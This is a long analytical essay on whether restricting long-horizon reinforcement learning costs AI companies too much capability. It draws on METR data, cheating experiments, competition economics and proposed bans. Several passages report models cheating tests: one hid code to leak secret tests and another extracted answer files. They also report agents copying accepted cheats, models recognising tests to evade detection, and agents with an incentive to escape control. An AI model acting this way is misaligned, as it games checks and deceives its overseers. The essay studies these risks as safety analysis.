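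METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

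These figures describe the competitor's overall ability, but they don't isolate the effect of a long training horizon. The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how far ahead an agent plans or how long its training attempts lasted. Successive models also differ in size, data, computation and tools, any of which could lengthen the time horizon.

The timing of the gains gives a rough idea of how much RL contributed. Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for time horizons had fallen from about 210 days historically to 135 days in 2025, as companies greatly expanded RL. That raises annual growth from about 3.3 times to 6.5 times. Even if RL caused the whole difference, it would account for a factor of two in that year, and Greenblatt noted that no very large jump had occurred. The forum post *METR Time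 Horizons* later put growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow once RL made up a sizable share of compute spending. Neither calculation separates RL on long tasks from RL on short ones.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

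METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most jobs and can be checked automatically, and RL works best under those conditions. The November update added work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

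Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with companies' data on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

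A restricted agent would therefore face its strongest competition in work like programming, where success is easy to check. Long-horizon RL has so far added less in work where success is vague or takes years to confirm, so restricting it would probably reduce capability less there.

### When cheating inflates the score

Programming is also where cheating is easiest to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

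The model's measured ability depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An automatic test that missed the cheating would have put the model's time horizon at least 24 times too high. METR considers none of the three figures reliable, partly because its tasks can't measure horizons that long. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

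This shows that measured reward can far exceed true performance in a leading model, but not that RL caused the difference. Controlled experiments provide better evidence that RL is the cause. *MONA* compared two training methods on the same coding task, and ordinary RL earned the higher reward but did worse on withheld tests. o3's reliance on beliefs about what the grader rewards grew during RL training.

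Later models may cheat less. OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assigned scope when its task is hard or impossible. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0.0%. If this result holds in real use, developers can remove at least some kinds of misbehavior without giving up long-horizon RL, which would weaken the case for a restricted design.

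Two sources give reasons to be careful about the zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside evidence that the model can recognize tests. METR had found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and said it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

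### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies increasingly run many agents that can see one another's work, and tests of single agents can badly underestimate how often such groups cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

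Agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If ten agents start a project and each independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will. If an automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the others may soon copy it.

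In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna partly because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment with empty records, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

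Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 34% cheated too. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect disappeared.

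Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. No submission was marked as accepted. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents gave warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

RL is only one possible explanation for this copying. Language models readily adopt solutions they see in their context, and an imitation learner would too. People also break rules more often when they see others do it. Switching from RL to imitation might therefore reduce how often cheating starts without stopping it from spreading. Vaid didn't compare models before and after RL, so the experiments don't show whether RL causes the copying.

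Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that a capable commercial agent need not cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat.

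### Is planning far ahead worth much?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that it often isn't. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, they distinguish AI systems with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from those with long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over a decade. They accept that long-term systems may exist, but ask whether one would beat people helped by short-term systems.

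Barak and Edelman's main reason for doubt is that the world becomes unpredictable over long periods. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every month. A planner whose initial information is 1,000 times as accurate as a rival's can then forecast only about ten months further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Beyond some point, a simple rule of thumb does as well as the best forecast. They compare this to weather forecasting, in which complex models have a large advantage for a few days and little after that.

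They therefore expect an AI engineer to be more useful than an AI chief executive. People can judge an engineer's design on its merits, but a firm might have to follow a decade-long strategy blindly before anyone knew whether it worked. They cite test scores of Swedish men, in which chief executives of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that firms would choose leaders with much higher scores if processing information quickly were the key to long-term decisions.

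Barak and Edelman add two technical arguments:

- RL may learn very slowly over long horizons. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining an attempt, 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 survives 1,000. Nearly all long attempts then fail and teach the model almost nothing.
- People may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. It is usually easier to check a solution than to find it, so a long-term system could also explain its results to a simpler one.

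They also doubt that training on separate short tasks would produce long-term goals. For example, an agent might write a faulty test now and accept a low score to collect high scores on later tasks. But training that rewards each task separately gives the agent no credit for those later scores. They concede in a footnote that long-term goals could still emerge by accident.

Two readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that all long-range strategies fail. The other said that science depends on long-term programs. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. The second reader also thought that many executives and politicians look no further than the next quarter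 or election.

Another objection is that an agent can benefit from caring about the distant future without predicting it in detail. Money, computers and influence are useful in most futures, so a long-horizon agent has reason to gather them even if it can't foresee how it will use them. Unpredictability makes these reserves more valuable, though it makes elaborate schemes less so. The agent can also revise its plan as events unfold.

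The Swedish scores are weak evidence too. They compare people within a narrow range of ability, and they show whom firms hire rather than who would do the job best. Barak and Edelman admit that firms might gain from choosing cleverer executives, but they find this implausible given how much executives earn.

Barak and Edelman wrote in their essay that RL had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. RL has since driven large gains in programming and mathematics, and agents trained with it have become better at recovering from mistakes, so fewer errors ruin an attempt. These advances weaken part of their argument, but RL is still harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as they expected.

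I find their argument convincing for plans that last years, but much less so for work that lasts days or weeks. Their category of short-term systems includes agents that write software, drive cars and trade shares, and some of these would have enough time to prepare to tamper. Developers could therefore probably give up year-long horizons without losing much capability, but the argument doesn't support the same conclusion about limiting an agent to an hour or a single step.

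### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have compared restricted and unrestricted agents on long, realistic tasks with equal computation. *MONA* used tasks that were short or simple, Zhai and colleagues allowed five searches, and METR compares finished models that differ in many ways.

A direct test would start with several copies of one base model. One copy would learn by RL from the final results of projects that take a person several days. Others would learn from human records, from approval of each step, or by RL with a strict limit on KL divergence. Every copy would have the same total budget, including wages for demonstrators and overseers. People not involved in the training would then check the finished work for hidden faults as well as success on automatic tests.

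The test would have to be large. If the two agents' true success rates were 50% and 40%, researchers would need about 385 independent projects per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 5 percentage points, they would need about 1,560 per agent. Checking the 770 projects in the first case, at two hours each, would take about 1,540 hours, which a large AI company could easily afford. Finding overseers who can judge the early steps of a week-long project would be harder, and the result for approval-based training would depend on how well they judged those steps.

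## Whether competing firms would accept the loss

A safer design helps only if companies use it, and a company that gives up performance may lose customers to rivals that don't. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for everything given up to make a system safer, which includes the capability cost and any extra money and time. Hiring overseers to rate an agent's actions mostly takes money, and testing a product for longer delays its release.

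### The argument that agents will win

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which predates commercial chatbots, that competition favors systems that act on their own. A tool AI only answers questions or makes predictions, and people decide what to do with its output. Branwen expected tools to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, though some people hoped they could be as intelligent without the danger. A tool has to wait for someone to approve and carry out each action. An agent can also treat its own learning as a series of actions, such as choosing which data to collect next, and RL can improve those choices.

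*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can become an agent. Suppose someone asks an AI planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the money, energy and influence they have. The tool is itself one of their most useful resources, so the best plan may be to let it run the project.

One reply to Branwen is that most of an agent's intelligence may come from learning to predict a huge fixed body of data, with RL adding little. A tool and an agent built on the same predictor would then be about equally intelligent, but the agent would still save its owner the time spent approving each step.

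The argument that competition will eliminate safer designs needs four premises:

1. Buyers pay more for systems that act on their own.
2. Such systems need long-horizon RL.
3. A company whose system performs slightly worse loses the market.
4. Companies don't pay for the harm their systems do.

### What buyers pay for

If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the simplest explanation for why companies build agents: users want them. There is good evidence of this demand, at least for programming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The company told investors that it wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments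 that last for weeks. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with 54% of enterprise coding.

Total revenue doesn't show how much buyers pay for autonomy, because it combines revenue from agents that work unattended with revenue from chatbots that answer questions. PitchBook put the annual revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's total revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by late May. Agents' share of revenue could be much larger than these figures suggest, because the figures may come from different months and other companies also build agents on Anthropic's models.

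Buyers pay much less for uses other than programming. Business customers pay an average of under $75 a month for each non-coding user, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is less than $900 a year, a normal price for office software and far below a salary. Most of these users probably use Claude as an assistant rather than handing whole jobs to it.

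The second premise is harder to support because a system can act on its own without being a long-horizon reward maximizer. A system trained to imitate a good support worker could answer customers all night. After training, an agent made with MONA can work without an overseer approving each step. Branwen's argument that agents beat tools therefore doesn't show that reward maximizers beat these designs. Nobody has yet compared reward maximizers with these designs on long projects with equal resources.

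### How far behind is too far?

The length of task that AI agents can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, so a loss of capability can be expressed as a delay. If an unrestricted agent can finish tasks k times as long as a restricted one can, the restricted agent is about

3.6 × log₂ k months behind.

An AI that can finish tasks only half as long as its rivals can is 3.6 months behind, and one that can finish tasks only a tenth as long is a year behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A US company that halved the length of tasks its AI can finish could therefore lose its lead over American rivals, and one that cut the length by a factor of 3 to 10 could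 also lose its lead over Chinese rivals. An imitator limited to human-level work would fall further behind every month.

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of what happens to a company that falls slightly behind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users disliked several of the company's models, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% in three months, to an estimated $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Subtracting that from the half-year total leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so quarterly growth had fallen from nearly 150% to 45%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) confirms the slowdown and gives final revenue as $17 billion.

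A temporary gap in quality thus seems to have slowed the company's growth without driving its customers away. This evidence covers only one quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including seasonal demand and customers' concerns about data retention. A fast-growing market can also hide a loss of market share. If the market had grown 80% that quarter, a company that grew 45% would have lost about a fifth of its share.

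According to PitchBook, customers might stay because they have built Claude Code into their software development. PitchBook considers the product a stronger advantage than Anthropic's lead on any benchmark, and it estimated that existing customers were spending 40% more than a year earlier. It made both assessments before the weak quarter.

Another reason is that most organizations change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. A hospital that needs 18 months to approve a new system has little reason to reject one for being three months behind the best. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, many buyers could accept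 a modest loss of capability.

AI companies themselves are an exception because they can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

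A company that used only restricted agents for its research might fall behind for this reason. If those agents multiplied its pace by 1.5 and a rival's unrestricted agents multiplied the rival's by 1.7, then after a year the company would have done 18 months of research at the old pace and the rival 20.4 months. The rival could then use its better models to increase its lead. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that automating AI research is Anthropic's core plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This makes the third premise much stronger inside AI companies than among their customers.

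The advantage may be smaller in research that is hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether leading agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. For now, restricted agents may lose less in choosing research questions than in writing and testing code.

A company could also sell restricted agents and keep an unrestricted one for its own research. The unrestricted agent would have the stronger incentive to tamper with its reward, and it would be working on the company's own computers, possibly on the programs that calculate that reward. Customer demand for safe products would not prevent this.

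### Paying in money instead of time

Large AI companies can spare money more easily than time. Mowshowitz says Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Hiring 10,000 overseers at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, about 1.5% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. They could work about 20 million hours a year, enough to rate every step of 12 million 100-step practice attempts at one minute per step. Anthropic could pay that many overseers, though it might have trouble finding enough people able to judge difficult work.

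A permanent loss of sales would be a more serious problem. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At the third-quarter rate, its revenue would take about 13 years to cover this, so it is relying on rapid growth. This gives it a reason to prefer safety measures that cost a fixed amount over designs that would make its products less competitive for years.

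### Who pays when an agent does harm?

Companies and their customers pay for some of the harm that agents cause. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned investors about legal obligations, security failures and liabilities that insurance may not cover. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may not keep up with agents. It is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it, or whether a contract can limit the resulting liability. These risks give sellers and buyers a financial reason to want reliable agents.

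Whether a buyer should choose a less capable but more reliable agent depends on how much damage a hidden fault does. In an invented example, an unrestricted agent does 90% of tasks correctly and leaves a hidden fault in 5%. A restricted agent does 80% correctly and leaves a hidden fault in 1%. Both visibly fail at the rest, which costs the buyer nothing. If a correct result is worth V and a hidden fault costs L, the unrestricted agent's advantage is

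0.10V − 0.04L.

The restricted agent is therefore the better purchase when a hidden fault costs more than 2.5 times what a correct result is worth. A fault is unlikely to cost that much in a first draft of an advertisement, but it easily can in a payment system or a medical record. Companies could sell restricted agents for such work without any law requiring it, if buyers can tell which agent has fewer hidden faults.

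Ordinary liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, sells an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion. So it would reject a safer design that cost $20 billion, even though the design would prevent five times as much expected damage. And if an agent took control of human institutions, no court could make the company pay.

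Amodei similarly says that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone won't ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives "do not line up".

A company may also have reasons to prevent harm that it wouldn't have to pay for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure permits Anthropic to give up profit, but doesn't set how much it should give up. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

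Competition for staff can also encourage safer practices. Amodei says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then often become interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz thinks this usually helps, but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them to show that they would fit in. Rivals are also less likely to copy a practice that makes their main product worse than one that is easy to adopt.

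### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic accepted a delay that no law required. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. CEO Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work.

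Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Two papers estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress: *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence).

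| Measure | What it delays | Predicted delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
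| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay has little effect in Lifland's model because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock similarly say that waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers can keep using the best model already available. The two sets of estimates agree partly because both use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. All the predicted delays are much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had earlier said could greatly reduce the risk.

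These forecasts estimate how much later dangerous AI would arrive, not how many customers Anthropic might lose. A delay also differs from a restricted design because the company can return to full speed afterwards. Anthropic did not say it would stop using long-horizon RL. The episode shows that one leading company will accept a temporary disadvantage, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a permanent one.

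In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry together. Fudan University summarizes a report that similarly argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

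Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay a month later partly contradicts this, but it is a small exception. After Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace on earlier occasions, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

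Researchers have also given companies little encouragement to adopt restricted designs early, since MONA's inventors advised against using it on the systems of 2025. If every company had to accept the same restriction, none would lose ground to the others, so they might all accept an alignment tax that would be too high for one company acting alone.

### A predictor built to compete with agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, hopes to avoid the choice between safety and usefulness by building a system that has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed this system, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that could explain its data, and another answers questions from those theories' predictions. Both parts estimate the uncertainty of their outputs.

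LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says that agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, or ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence without the goals. It also differs from an imitation learner. If many people write that a useless remedy works, an imitator will tend to write the same thing. Scientist AI should instead try to explain why people write this, and might conclude that they recover on their own and credit the remedy.

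Scientist AI is designed without the ability to act. It could estimate which of ten experiments would be most informative, but a person or another machine would have to run it. This matters little when an experiment takes months, but a great deal when a company wants a server repaired at night. If Branwen is right that agents learn faster by choosing their own data, Scientist AI could also learn less than an agent built with the same computing power.

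LawZero hopes to make up for some of this by selling the system's predictions of harm to people who use agents. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the probability is above a threshold. An agent couldn't influence the estimate by offering high rewards, because the predictor doesn't seek reward.

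The guard also has to allow for its own uncertainty. Researchers at the Quebec AI institute Mila studied how to limit the probability of harm when nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is true. They look for hypotheses that are both plausible and cautious, for example by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm it predicts and choosing the one with the highest product.

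| Hypothesis (invented figures) | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is an unused copy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Another program needs the file | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.036 |
| The file controls a safety system | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

Suppose an agent wants to delete this file and the threshold is 5%. The average chance of harm is about 4.6%, so a guard that used the average would allow the deletion. The cautious guard uses the second hypothesis, under which the chance of harm is 40%, and blocks the deletion. Like the pessimistic agent, this guard will block some useful actions.

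Those mistaken blocks are part of the alignment tax. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guard wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, someone has to review about 100 actions, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. The company also has to pay for the guard's computation. A bank might consider this reasonable, while a mobile game company might turn the guard off. The guard could still miss a harmful plan whose actions are each harmless alone, unless it also examines the actions together.

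Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case for a predictor that makes honest predictions and pursues no goals of its own. A mathematical safety case can't show how such a system would perform against commercial agents.

LawZero also has far less money than the companies it wants to influence. SiliconANGLE reports that it began with 15 employees and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. Anthropic took in $30 million about every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. *How to keep AI in check?*, from the Canadian publication Be Giant, gives LawZero's funding as $40 million, possibly in Canadian dollars.

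LawZero (2025) later announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, and NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. LawZero said it needed such resources to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components at scale, so the full system was evidently still in development. If Scientist AI does poorly against commercial agents in the next few years, the difference in funding could explain much of the result.

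### Building an agent out of a predictor

Even if Scientist AI has no goals, its users do, and they could build an agent around it with a short program:

1. The program describes the current situation to the predictor and lists some possible actions.
2. It asks how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal.
3. It carries out the action with the highest probability.
4. It adds the result to the description and starts again.

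The predictor only answers questions, but the whole system chooses actions for their results. If the user asks about sales five years from now, the system optimizes over five years, even though nobody trained it on five-year outcomes.

Whether this system would tamper depends on the question it is asked. Suppose a user wants $1 million in sales and has a dashboard that shows the total.

| Action (invented figures) | Chance that the dashboard shows $1 million | Chance that sales really reach $1 million |
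|---|---|---|
| Call existing customers | 30% | 30% |
| Offer a discount | 45% | 44% |
| Edit the dashboard | 98% | 5% |

If a program queries an honest predictor about the dashboard, it will edit the dashboard, because the predictor will correctly predict that this would work. If it queries the predictor about real sales instead, it will offer a discount. The user can state this goal in words, so the system doesn't have to infer it from the dashboard's readings. This advantage depends on the predictor interpreting "real sales" as the user does. If it learned about sales mainly from records, it might take the phrase to mean whatever the records will show.

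Safety also depends on where the possible actions come from. If an imitator of a human manager suggests 100 actions and the program takes the best, the limit on harm is the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. If the program searches through billions of actions, the limit provides almost no protection. A third kind of program could only predict what a careful employee would do next and then do it, but the whole system would then be an imitator, with the same safety and the same limit on capability.

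Scientist AI is still useful despite this objection, because the same predictor can check each action before the program carries it out. A user who asked whether editing the dashboard would deceive anyone should get an honest yes. But the user has to ask, which takes time, and the answer sometimes rules out the most profitable action. LawZero could build the check into any version it sells, though a rival with a similar predictor could leave it out.

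Users would also have a commercial reason to replace the loop. Comparing 100 actions at every step takes 100 predictions, which is slow and expensive. A company could save the loop's most successful attempts, train a single network to reproduce them, and then improve that network by RL on final results. The product would be faster, but the network would have the incentive to tamper that the company had avoided by starting with a predictor.

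## Proposals to restrict long-horizon reinforcement learning

A law that bound every company equally would remove the fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), published in Science, proposes such a law. Under the proposal, governments would stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

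### The proposed ban

A long-term planning agent (LTPA) is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that long-horizon RL agents are the central example in current research. Cohen and colleagues argue that other long-term planners share these agents' incentive to deceive people and escape human control.

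Some long-term planning agents (LTPAs) would be harmless, and Cohen thinks some would be "magnificent". The case for a ban is that nobody knows how to identify or build the safe ones. Testing a very capable agent by giving it a real chance to escape control is dangerous because it may succeed, and an agent that recognizes a fake chance can behave well until its developer releases it.

Cohen expects tests with fake escape opportunities to work for years and then suddenly stop working. If an agent tries to escape whenever it believes the chance is real, and recognizes each test with probability r, it passes ten independent tests with probability r¹⁰. That is about 0.1% for r = 0.5 and 90% for r = 0.99. A long record of catching easily fooled agents is therefore poor evidence that the tests will catch agents that usually recognize them.

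Tests can still reveal something about motives. The o3 experiment measured reward-seeking without giving the model a chance to escape, though it would have missed a model that hid its motives equally well whatever it believed about the grader. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in Science, classes loss of control among risks with only partial evidence and treats experts' disagreement about such risks as a reason for governments to speed up the production of evidence. Cohen could accept this for weaker agents, but his argument implies that the decisive evidence would come only from agents too dangerous to test.

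The ban applies only above a certain level of capability. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, quotes Cohen and co-authors' rule, under which a system counts as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous abilities. This avoids relying on capability tests, which an agent could fail on purpose. The agent can't change how much computation its developer used. But Osogami points out that Cohen and co-authors don't specify how much is enough, and that training computation is the only specific measure they suggest.

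According to Cohen's interview, regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, then estimate the resources and kind of training required to produce them. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and production controls, so that a regulator can find a project before the agent exists. To apply the definition, the regulator would need to know what the training rewards, how long after an action a reward can still strengthen that action, and how much computation the training uses.

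For other countries, Cohen suggests treaties with verification, or limits on access to the necessary resources. If a ban is not politically feasible, controlling hardware exports and requiring companies to disclose their safety tests could help in the meantime. He would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced long-term planning agent was safe.

### Applying the definition

The definition depends on how a system chooses its actions, so the ban can cover one product but not another that looks the same to a customer. The table assumes that every system is capable enough for the ban to matter.

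| System | What it chooses actions for | Is it an LTPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on ratings of single replies | The rating of the current reply | Probably not |
| Chatbot rewarded when a user renews a subscription a year later | An effect a year away | Yes |
| Coding agent trained on tasks lasting hours | The result of the whole task | Depends on what counts as long |
| MONA agent | An overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be | Probably not, if a person makes the forecast |
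| Imitator that repeatedly predicts an employee's next action | Resemblance to a person | No, even if it runs for months |
| Predictor in a loop that picks the action most likely to meet a five-year sales goal | Results over five years | Yes, even without any RL |
| Pessimistic agent or reward learner with a long horizon | Cautious or uncertain estimates of long-term results | Yes |

A ban on all reinforcement learning would cover too much. Both chatbots are trained with it, but the one rated right after each reply isn't rewarded for influencing the user next year. Rewarding the other for renewal does reward such long-term influence, and might teach the chatbot to make the user dependent on it.

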